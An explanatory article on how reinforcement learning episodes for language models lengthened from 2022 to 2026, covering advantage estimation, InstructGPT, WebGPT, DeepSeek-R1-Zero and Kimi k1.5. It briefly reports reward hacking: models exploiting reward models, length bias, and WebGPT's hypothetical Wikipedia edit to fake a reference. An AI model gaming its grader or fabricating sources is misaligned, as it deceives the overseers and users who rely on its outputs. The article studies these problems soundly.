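# Growth in reinforcement learning episode length for frontier language models, 2022 to 2026

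## What an episode is and how its length is measured

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it act, grading the results, and adjusting the system so that highly graded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. An episode is the stretch of activity that one grade covers. For the chat models of 2022, an episode was typically one reply to one message. By 2026, it could be a coding job that took several hours and about 700,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

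Episode length matters because a grade can reflect only what has happened by the time it is given. If a careless shortcut breaks a program an hour later, training can discourage the shortcut only if the episode is still running when the program breaks. The literature measures length in several ways, and these measures diverge often enough that a figure without its unit is of little use.

### A chat reply and a coding task

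RL takes its vocabulary from older work on games and control. At each step the system is in some *state* and takes an *action*. The *policy* is whatever turns the one into the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as a function from states to probability distributions over actions, and for a language model the policy is simply the model, since producing probabilities for the next token is what a language model does. A *reward* is a number that scores a step. The *return* from step t onward adds up the rewards still to come:

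Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. At γ = 1, the reward does not shrink.

In chat training, the state is a prompt from a dataset and the action is the model's reply. A reward model, a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer, scores the reply, and the episode ends. The reply does not affect the next prompt, which also comes from the dataset.

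Coding tasks are more complex. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs them. Each task consists of an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature), a code repository frozen at a particular version, and a set of tests. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it alternates between generating text and running commands or editing files. When it stops, the training software extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch in a separate sandbox and runs the tests. A patch that fails the tests or cannot be applied scores zero. The trainer samples eight rollouts for each task, where a rollout is one sampled execution of the episode.

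As Wolfe notes in *Agentic RL*, the state here includes text, files and everything else in the environment that the model can change, and the model sees only the parts it has looked at. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the contrast with chat-style training. It defines chat-style training as a decision process with a horizon of T = 1 and γ = 1, in which the model takes one action in response to one prompt and the objective is the expected score of that action. In the agentic version, T is greater than 1, the model receives an observation of the state instead of the state itself, and the objective is the expected value of a discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), with γ strictly below 1. The reward function also allows intermediate rewards for partial progress. Amazon's coding runs don't use intermediate rewards and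 rely on the tests at the end.

An episode can end before the task is finished. In the open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), a rollout ends when the model gives a final response with no further tool calls, exhausts a budget of calls or iterations, or reaches a limit on generation or context length, or when something crashes. An episode also differs from a session, which is a continuous period of interaction with a user. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) notes that one session can contain several episodes or none, and that an episode can span several sessions if the system keeps its state in between.

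### From one grade to many tokens

Suppose the only reward, R, arrives at the end. The training algorithm has to turn that single number into a change in the model's weights. The probability of a whole rollout is a product: the probability of each action the policy chose, times the probability of each response the environment gave. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and when one differentiates that sum with respect to the weights, the environment's terms vanish, because the weights do not enter into how a compiler or a test suite responds to a given command. What remains is the policy gradient:

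∇J = E[ Σₜ (R − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

J is the expected return, E is an average over rollouts, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. Each ∇ log π term is the direction in weight space that makes that action more likely. The factor in front, R − b, sets how far to move and whether to move towards the action or away from it. The baseline b is an estimate of a typical rollout's return. Subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy, and does not change the estimate's expected value as long as b does not depend on the action. R − b estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the rollout did than expected.

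The model gets no direct credit or blame for text it did not write. Trainers usually mask tool output, such as a program's printout, so that it doesn't contribute to the loss, but the model can still use it when choosing later actions.

There are two common ways to get the baseline. One is to train a value function, a further network that predicts the return from each point in the rollout. The other is to run the same task several times and compare. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the second as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sampling 64 answers to each mathematics question. For rollout i in a group of n,

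Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

and every token of the rollout receives the same Aᵢ. The division by the standard deviation is optional. It gives extra weight to tasks where nearly all the rollouts agree, and a variant called Dr. GRPO drops it for that reason, at the price of a weaker signal from hard tasks that only one rollout in the group solves.

A made-up group of four attempts to fix the same bug shows what this does.

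| Rollout | What happened | Reward | Reward minus mean | Scaled by std |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searches the wrong module for ten turns, then finds the bug and fixes it | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| B | Opens the right file at once, but the fix breaks another test | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | Patches the symptom and leaves the cause | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | Runs out of tokens | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

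The mean reward is 0.25, so every token of rollout A gets an advantage of +0.75, including those from the ten turns it wasted in the wrong module, and every token of rollout B gets −0.25, including those that opened the right file. These errors should average out over many groups if opening the right file occurs more often in rollouts that succeed than in rollouts that fail. If all four rollouts had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

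Tokens within a rollout get equal weight, but tokens in different rollouts do not always. Standard GRPO divides each rollout's loss by its number of tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which two completions of four and seven tokens have the same advantage, but each token gets a gradient of 0.25 in the shorter one and about 0.14 in the longer one. A long failure is therefore penalized less per token than a short one. Dividing by a constant, or by the total number of tokens in the batch, removes the difference.

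A discount factor γ below 1 would also break the equality. If the only reward, R, comes at the final step T, the return from step t is γᵀ⁻ᵗ R, so earlier actions would receive less. Zhang and colleagues include such a factor in their agentic formula. The group-relative rule has none, and according to the textbook virtually all implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) set γ to 1. The reasoning is that the score applies to the whole reply, so there is no principled reason to discount its opening words. The textbook says discounting may return for agents, whose tool calls are distinct decisions with their own consequences. That seems plausible, but how much a given γ would reduce early returns depends on what counts as a step.

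### One action or three hundred

A 300-token chat reply is one action if the unit of action is the whole response, and 300 actions if the unit is the token. With tokens as actions, each state is the prompt plus everything written so far. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training agents, defines an action as the entire output of one call to the model. A coding rollout with 40 model calls and 12,000 generated tokens is therefore 1, 40 or 12,000 actions long, depending on which definition is used.

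Whether an action is a whole reply or a single token often makes no difference to the update. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so pushing up a 300-token reply with an advantage of 0.75 is the same as pushing up each of its tokens with that advantage. The choice matters when part of the algorithm works step by step. For example, a value function can give each token its own advantage. Discounting also depends heavily on the choice. At γ = 0.99, if each model call is a step, a reward 40 calls ahead keeps about 67 per cent of its value. If each token is a step, a reward 1,000 tokens ahead, which is only a page or two of text, keeps about 0.004 per cent.

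It also means that the horizon T is hard to compare across papers. Zhang and colleagues set T = 1 for training on single responses, while Wolfe describes the same kind of training with each token as an action, which puts T in the hundreds. Setting T = 1 also hides much of the growth in response length. The textbook reports that reasoning problems can take from 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens per answer, but an answer of that length still counts as one action, the same as a one-line greeting.

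### Tokens, turns and hours

Generated tokens are the ones the model wrote, and the only ones that training directly makes more or less likely. Total tokens also include the prompt and tool outputs. The total can be much larger, since a command of a dozen tokens can print a file of several thousand. A turn is one model output followed by one response from the environment or the user. The number of tool calls is roughly the number of turns, but the two can differ because some harnesses (the software that runs an agent and gives it its tools) let a model make several calls at once.

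Even "total tokens" is ambiguous. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a paper on automated research, measures its runs in cumulative input and output tokens. An agent's model usually rereads its history at every call, and a cumulative count includes each rereading. Suppose an agent makes 40 calls, with 1,000 tokens in the context at the first call and 1,000 more at each call after that. The final context is 40,000 tokens long, but the cumulative input is 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 40,000 = 820,000 tokens. The cumulative count tracks computation more closely, while the final context length better reflects how much happened in the rollout.

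*Stateless Language Agents* argues that wall-clock time mixes the speed of the model, the running time of the evaluator and the overhead of the system. It also depends on how much runs in parallel, because several agents working side by side can use far more computation in an hour than one agent can. In the Amazon traces that Yan and colleagues sampled from two training campaigns, waiting for the model to produce its next action took up 74 to 91 per cent of a sandbox's lifetime, so hours in that system mostly measured how fast the servers generated text. Faster servers would have shortened the episodes without removing any turns. The grading tests had a limit of 1,800 seconds, so they could lengthen an episode by up to half an hour while the model wrote nothing.

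The best unit for episode length depends on the purpose. Turns and tool calls come closest to counting the chances a model has to change something outside its own text and then see the result. Tokens are better for comparing compute use, and hours are mainly useful for estimating how long a batch of training data will take to arrive.

### Ceilings and averages

Many published lengths are maximums set in advance, at which the trainer cuts a rollout off, and typical rollouts may be much shorter. DeepSeekMath trained with a maximum length of 1,024 tokens, and most of Amazon's coding runs allowed 16,384 tokens after the prompt. Some systems, such as Rufus-Air, limit calls, iterations and tokens at the same time, and the first limit a rollout reaches is the one that applies.

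An observed mean is better evidence until many episodes reach the length limit. *EARL* (Tan, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. Each episode was a game of about three turns, and GPU memory limited it to 8,192 tokens. The model wrote more per turn as training went on. By training step 13, episode length had reached the limit and truncated reasoning began to contaminate the training data. Learning collapsed after step 15. This was one small model in a toy game, but the statistical problem would be the same anywhere. Once many rollouts reach the limit, their average length mostly reflects the limit, and nobody can tell how long they would have run without it. A count of turns would also have missed the growth, because the game stayed at about three turns while the text within them grew to thousands of tokens.

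### Context, deployment and human time

Tan and colleagues use the term "episode-level context length" for the cumulative tokens of an episode. The term is accurate as long as the whole episode stays in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can read at once and is set by the model and the software serving it. Chen and colleagues distinguish the context window from task horizon and memory, which are often confused with it. Task horizon is the number of sequential decisions a task requires. Memory is a property of the whole system, and refers to whether information from one step or session is still available at a later one. The three can vary independently. A harness that summarises or discards old material can let a model complete a long task with a short window, a technique known as compaction when a summary replaces a full context. A model with a very large window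 can start every session with no information from earlier ones. A chatbot that stores a user's preferences has long-term memory even if it has never been given a long task. So the size of a context window sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on the length of the episodes a model trained on.

The length of a run in deployment is also a poor guide to the length of training episodes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models, describes a single autonomous run in which Kimi K3 spent 48 hours designing, optimising and verifying a small chip. Such a run does not require training on 48-hour episodes. The model may have been trained on much shorter ones and kept going because the harness kept supplying the next step.

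Another measure is the time a person would need for the same task. The evaluation organisation METR bases its time horizon, a measure of capability, on this time, and the time horizon is easily mistaken for the length of a run. In another of Moonshot's examples, Kimi K3 reproduced a set of known relations in computational astrophysics in about two hours. The company estimates that the work would typically take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. At forty working hours a week, that is 40 to 80 hours, or 20 to 40 times as long as the model took. The ratio is probably not typical, because developers pick such examples to show their models at their best. Neither the model's two hours nor the researcher's estimated one to two weeks gives the length of any episode in the model's training.

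## 2022 to mid-2024: one response per episode

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for later chat models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, into one that follows instructions. Each episode in the RL stage consisted of a single response.

### InstructGPT's RL stage

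Before RL began, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine model responses to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gap between two responses' scores gives the probability that a contractor would prefer the higher-scoring one, which is about 73 per cent for a gap of one point.

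The RL stage then repeated a short loop. The software drew a prompt from about 31,000 that customers had typed into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. The model wrote one response, the reward model scored it, the software subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the episode ended. Ouyang and colleagues call this a "bandit environment", after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine on which one pull has no effect on the next. Training maximised

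E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + c E[ log π(z) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and π₀ the fine-tuned model it started from. The logarithm measures how much likelier the response has become since RL began. With β at 0.02, a response that has become 22,000 times as likely costs 0.2 points. The penalty is there because a model can learn to write text that scores well and reads badly, and staying near the starting model makes that harder. The last term pays the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text, z. OpenAI added it after RL had worsened results on some standard benchmarks, and set c to 27.8. (The paper writes c as γ, but it has nothing to do with discounting.)

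OpenAI ran 256,000 episodes, about eight per prompt, in batches of 512. It updated the model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the model, and did not discount rewards. The context window was 2,000 tokens, with at most 1,000 for the prompt and 1,000 for the response. Most episodes were probably much shorter, since the median training prompt had 62 tokens and the median answer that contractors wrote for a customer's prompt had 39.

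### What the grade measured

The reward was a prediction of how a contractor would rank a response before anyone had used it. The score for a cover letter, for example, could reflect whether it read well to a contractor, but not whether it led to an interview. The contractors hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. They agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the preferences of contractors outside their training data with about 70 per cent accuracy.

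For a while the contractors also marked outputs as "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. A toxic paragraph does harm in a customer's chatbot but may be useful to someone building a toxicity filter, and the contractor could not know which use was intended. OpenAI replaced the label with questions that contractors could answer from the text alone, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

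*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a simpler example of the same limit. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A dead link looks the same as a working one until someone clicks on it, and Anthropic did not expect the workers to do much fact-checking. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to score responses on whether they appeared to cite a source, not on whether the link worked.

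### Conversations, one reply at a time

Each reply in a conversation affects what the user writes next, but RL in this period mostly ignored this effect. Anthropic's crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, which typically gave about four comparisons per conversation. To build RL prompts, Bai and colleagues cut conversations off after a human message. They added several hundred thousand prompts written by a language model. The model in training then generated one reply of at most 128 tokens. The reward model took the whole conversation as input but scored only that reply. The discount factor γ was 1.

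The model generated only one response per prompt, as the paper's appendix makes clear. The main text can read as if training covered several turns, because it calls a full conversation a "trajectory" and each response a "timestep". Anthropic planned to train on several turns later, and noted that this would require a second model to play the human.

Suppose a user asks how to get a stain out of a shirt, the assistant recommends bleach, and two messages later the user reports that the shirt is ruined. An episode that starts with that report can teach the model to apologise and suggest something useful, but not to stop recommending bleach, because that advice is now part of the prompt, and training does not adjust the probability of text in the prompt. The advice may have been graded in its own episode, but that grade came before the user had tried it.

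Anthropic measured a drawback of training this way. Scores during RL predicted a larger improvement than crowdworkers saw when they talked to the trained models. In training, the model added one reply to a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests, one of the two models being compared had written every earlier assistant turn. Bai and colleagues found that this difference explained a significant part of the discrepancy, and that errors in the reward model also contributed.

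*Constitutional AI* (2022) also describes Anthropic's comparison data as a prompt and a pair of responses. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the same arrangement on a larger scale, with 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected from dialogues averaging 3.9 turns. The responses averaged 234 tokens, compared with 88 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Both scored the latest response, using the earlier turns as context.

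Meta's early versions used rejection sampling instead of PPO. In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to a prompt and then trains on the one with the highest score. Later versions applied PPO on top. With both methods, each score covered one reply.

### The case for treating a response as one action

Each InstructGPT episode contained one response, but the training algorithm treated every token as a separate action and used a value function to estimate how well a partial response would turn out. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argued that neither was necessary for RLHF.

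Ahmadian and colleagues argued against using a value function to train language models. The reward model scores only finished responses, so the value function has to estimate a reward for unfinished ones, which have no true reward. Writing a token has a certain result, since it simply adds the token to the text. The whole process can therefore be reduced to a prompt, one choice of response and one score. Value functions are usually used to reduce noise in the gradient, though they add some bias. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that there is much less noise to remove in language models than in games or robotics, where training often starts from a random policy, because a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step.

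In place of a value function, they sampled k responses to each prompt and compared each response with the average of the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1)

This method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), is closely related to GRPO. In the previous section's made-up example of four bug fixes, the successful rollout would get 1 − 0 = 1, whereas subtracting the group mean gave 0.75.

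The experiments tested the methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dialogue data, using models with about 7 billion parameters. Each method's score was how often GPT-4 preferred its output to a reference response.

| Method | Unit of action | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | Response | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | Response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
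| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The two middle rows give the fairest test of the unit of action, and they differ by only 0.3 to 3 percentage points. PPO's deficit is much larger, but its replies in the Llama dialogue test averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, and better tuning might well have closed some of the gap. The results suggest that treating the response as one action lost nothing here and saved the memory a value function needs. They may not carry over to agents, because once a website or a test suite responds in the middle of an episode, the next state is no longer just the old text plus one more token.

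### Longer replies from the same kind of episode

RLHF often made replies longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *A Long Way to Go* by training Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference data: web questions with human ratings, technical questions from Stack Exchange with preferences based on upvotes, and multi-turn dialogues with machine-generated preferences.

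"A Long Way to Go" (Singhal et al., 2023) separates the effect of length from other causes of higher scores by sorting responses into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the average score in each bin before and after PPO. If the model had improved only by writing more, scores within a bin would not change. The paper also reports PPO runs that replaced the reward model with a formula based only on how close a response came to a target length.

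| | Web questions | Stack Exchange | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reply before PPO | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Mean reply after PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, because PPO lengthened the answers to web questions so much that few length bins contained responses from both before and after PPO. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15 per cent. The win rates were judged by language models instead of people, and these judges may be biased towards longer answers. But that bias can't fully explain the last row. On the web questions, the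 length-only model averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of the time, while picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty prevented padding and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

They traced most of the effect to the reward models. In the human ratings, upvotes and synthetic labels used for training, the longer response won only 56 to 63 per cent of comparisons. The reward models favoured length much more strongly, with a correlation of 0.55 to 0.72 between score and length among eight responses to the same prompt. On Stack Exchange, balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often shortened replies to 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO. These replies beat the standard PPO model's 57 per cent of the time. The same fix worked less well on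 the dialogues, and on the web questions it left the reward model barely better than chance.

These episodes grew longer in tokens, and more than doubled on the web questions, but the reward model still scored each answer when the text ended. Whether an answer was 100 tokens or 230, no program ran and no user replied before it was scored. Longer answers gave the reward model more text to score, but the reward still didn't include the answer's effects on the reader.

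### WebGPT, an early exception

The web questions in that experiment came from *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI project whose own episodes were much longer. *WebGPT* gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step, the model read a written summary that included the question and the text of the current page, then issued one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Each step began with a fresh context, so the summary was the model's only memory of what it had done. When the browsing ended, the model wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted, and a reward model scored the answer and its references. During RL, the limit on browsing actions varied at random between 20 and 100, and the discount factor was 1.

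Here the reward did reflect the consequences of earlier actions. A badly chosen search could leave the model without a decent source thirty actions later, which would lower the final score. But the score still predicted a human judgement of text. Contractors compared pairs of answers and checked whether the references supported the claims, but OpenAI did not ask them to research the facts independently.

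Nakano and colleagues also saw a risk in rewarding actions on the live web. A model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and RL would probably reinforce this behavior if it occurred. Their browser only let WebGPT run searches and follow existing links, and they judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low.

RL improved WebGPT's answers only slightly. Judges preferred the largest RL-trained model's answers 58 per cent of the time over those of the same model trained only on human demonstrations. Sampling 64 answers from the demonstration-trained model and keeping the one with the highest reward score did better, at 68 per cent. Combining the two methods added little, so OpenAI left RL out of the final WebGPT models.

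Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Sampling 64 times lets the model visit many more pages and evaluate in hindsight what it found. It also needs no tuning. The reward model may have been harder to exploit through sampling, because most of its training data came from models trained without RL.

Long episodes also slowed training. Each round of PPO took several hours, and the largest model trained for only 18 rounds. The team followed each browsing episode with 15 extra episodes in which the model only wrote a new answer from the same references. This roughly doubled how much the model learned from a given amount of data, but 15 of every 16 graded answers involved no new browsing.

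These results gave other developers little reason to copy the RL stage. WebGPT needed a custom browser and about 6,000 human demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each, or some 1,500 hours in total. The RL stage of InstructGPT, which came out three months later, needed only prompts that customers had already typed and a reward model to score the replies. InstructGPT's labellers preferred its largest model's outputs to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. Most laboratories probably chose one-response episodes because they were cheaper and simpler and could produce results this good.

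## Late 2024 to mid-2025: long reasoning before a checked answer

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI said it had taught the model to reason this way through large-scale RL, and that accuracy rose with both more RL and more reasoning per question. Its main example was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition in which every answer is a whole number. On the 2024 papers, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on a single attempt, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model, solved 12 per cent.

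OpenAI published almost nothing that would let an outsider measure episode length. It did not disclose the algorithm, the reward, the training questions or the length of responses in training. Its graphs of accuracy against computing power had no numbers on the computing axis. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest. The closest available figure was a deployment limit of 32,768 tokens, including hidden reasoning, on what the preview model could write through OpenAI's API. The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a mid-2025 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, that OpenAI had started o1 from carefully curated examples of reasoning, but he gave no source.

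Much better evidence became available on 20 January 2025, when two Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, released reasoning models and described how they had trained them.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's questions and rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, some of which used written examples. It trained R1-Zero with RL alone, which makes R1-Zero easier to learn from. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had pretrained on web pages and books but not fine-tuned to answer questions.

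Each prompt combined a question with a short description of a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering. The model had to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The prompt did not explain how to reason, because DeepSeek wanted to see what RL would produce without guidance.

The paper's reasoning data for RL included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The prompts were short, averaging 122 tokens in mathematics. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to tell whether they were correct.

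The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy in mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared tests. The format part rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside the right tags.

DeepSeek did not use a reward model for these questions, because it had found that models learn to exploit reward models during long runs. The problem recurred when DeepSeek used a reward model for helpfulness in training R1. In one experiment, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, got worse.

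For each question, the software sampled 16 responses and computed their group-relative advantages. Each of the run's 10,400 updates used 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million graded responses, compared with 256,000 in InstructGPT's RL stage. The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours.

Checking answers is harder to exploit than a reward model, but it can still reward bad reasoning. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and every token of a lucky guess gets the same positive advantage as a sound derivation. To reduce this problem, Moonshot removed multiple-choice questions from its data, along with any question that a model could guess correctly within eight attempts without reasoning.

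### How R1-Zero's responses grew

The maximum response length was 32,768 tokens (32 times DeepSeekMath's 1,024) until about update 8,200, and 65,536 after that. Mean length rose steadily through the run. Guo and colleagues chart this rise but give no exact figures, saying only that the model came to generate "hundreds to thousands of tokens" of reasoning. In the chart, the mean reaches roughly 10,000 tokens shortly before the limit changed.

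R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts gave 86.7 per cent. The gains were largest on hard questions. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, accuracy on the easiest three of five difficulty levels quickly reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 per cent over the run.

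The wording of the reasoning also changed. DeepSeek counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after update 8,000. In one response from the middle of training, the model stopped during an algebra problem, wrote "That's an aha moment I can flag here", and began again. People called such passages aha moments and often cited them as a sign that RL had taught the model to reflect.

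When DeepSeek doubled the token limit, both response length and accuracy jumped, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the higher limit. This suggests that the old limit had been cutting some responses short, even though it was about three times the mean response length. A response that runs out of tokens before giving an answer scores zero for accuracy, so a limit acts as a severe length penalty on only the longest responses.

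### Kimi k1.5 and unfinished responses

Moonshot's *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes RL with a context window of 128,000 tokens, four times R1-Zero's initial limit. The reward was again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model scored 77.5 per cent on AIME 2024, almost the same as R1-Zero.

At that length, waiting for the longest responses wastes a lot of hardware time. Suppose most responses in a batch finish within 8,000 tokens and one runs to 128,000. In the simplest form of RL, the update can't happen until the longest one is done, so most of the hardware sits idle most of the time. In *Lecture 5*, a course lecture on reasoning models, Lambert says that when the research institute Ai2 later trained Olmo 3, the GPUs that update the weights were idle about 75 per cent of the time, and generating responses took 5 to 14 times as much computing as learning from them.

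Moonshot's solution was partial rollouts. The software gave each response a fixed token budget per iteration. It sent finished responses to the grader and stored unfinished ones for the model to continue in the next iteration. With a hypothetical budget of 32,000 tokens, a 128,000-token response would take four iterations, and the short responses in each iteration would not have to wait for it. The software also stopped responses early if they had started repeating themselves.

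Spreading a long response over several iterations also introduces an error. The model's weights change between iterations, so the end of the response comes from a newer version of the model than the beginning, but the policy gradient assumes that the current model wrote all of it. The error is probably small if the weights change only a little each time, but it grows with the number of iterations that the response spans.

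An episode is still one response with one grade, but it can span several training iterations. In the chat era, every response in a batch had to finish before the next update, so each episode fit within one iteration.

### Raising the limit in stages

Many responses that reach a high length limit early in training are wrong, so generating them in full wastes compute. Several open recipes therefore started with a low limit. DeepScaleR, a Berkeley project from February 2025, trained a small model that already wrote long chains of thought because DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on R1's outputs. Before this training, the model's wrong answers on AIME were about three times as long as its right ones. The team first set the limit at 8,000 tokens, and mean length fell from about 5,500 tokens to about 3,500 while accuracy rose. When the team raised the limit to 16,000, responses lengthened again. The final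 limit was 24,000.

*MiniMax-M1* (MiniMax, 2025) describes a similar schedule on a much larger model. MiniMax, a Chinese company, raised the response length limit from 40,000 tokens to 80,000 in steps of 8,000. One of its signals for the next step was that the longest 1 per cent of responses were nearing the current limit.

*DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, kept one limit of 20,480 tokens throughout but penalized responses gradually as they approached it. The penalty began at 16,384 tokens and grew linearly to one full point at the limit. Yu and colleagues were worried that a sharp cutoff would confuse the model by scoring sound reasoning that ran slightly too long the same as nonsense.

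| Recipe | Starting point | Limit during RL (tokens) | AIME 2024, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, 671 billion parameters | 32,768, then 65,536 | 15.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot's own model, fine-tuned on reasoning | Up to 128,000 (whole context) | 77.5% at the end |
| DeepScaleR | Fine-tuned model, 1.5 billion parameters | 8,000, then 16,000, then 24,000 | 28.8% → 43.1% |
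| DAPO | Base model, 32 billion parameters | 20,480 throughout | near 0% → 50% |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax's own model, 456 billion parameters | 40,000, rising to 80,000 | 83.3% at 40,000; 86.0% at 80,000 |

The recipes started from very different models, so the last column can't show which limit was best. MiniMax-M1 provides the closest comparison of limits because MiniMax released versions from both ends of its schedule. The 80,000-token version scored 2.7 percentage points higher than the 40,000-token version, a difference of less than one problem on a set of thirty, but it had also trained for longer. AIME may have been too easy by then to show much difference.

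### Why responses lengthened

The simplest explanation for longer responses is that extra reasoning raises accuracy. Suppose 4 of 16 responses to a question include a check of the work, and checking makes a right answer more likely. Those four will have positive advantages more often than the other twelve. The update then makes checking more common, and because checking takes tokens, responses get longer even without a reward for length.

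R1's results fit this explanation. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8 per cent. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7 per cent. When Guo and colleagues let GPT-4o vote among 16 separate attempts, it barely improved, even though the attempts took more tokens in total than R1 used. A model can build on and correct its earlier work within a long chain of thought, but not across separate attempts. R1 and GPT-4o also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

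Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth comes from GRPO's division by response length. This division weakens the per-token penalty on long failures, which they argued teaches a model to prefer long wrong answers to short wrong ones.

In a made-up group of four answers to the same question, two are right and two are wrong. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. One wrong answer has 500 tokens and the other has 5,000. Dr. GRPO, a correction proposed by Liu and colleagues, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each wrong answer's advantage is −0.5. It then divides by a constant, here 5,000, whatever the answer's length.

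| | Short wrong answer | Long wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
| GRPO, weight on each token | −1 / 500 = −0.002 | −1 / 5,000 = −0.0002 |
| GRPO, sum over the response | −1 | −1 |
| Dr. GRPO, weight on each token | −0.5 / 5,000 = −0.0001 | −0.5 / 5,000 = −0.0001 |
| Dr. GRPO, sum over the response | −0.05 | −0.5 |

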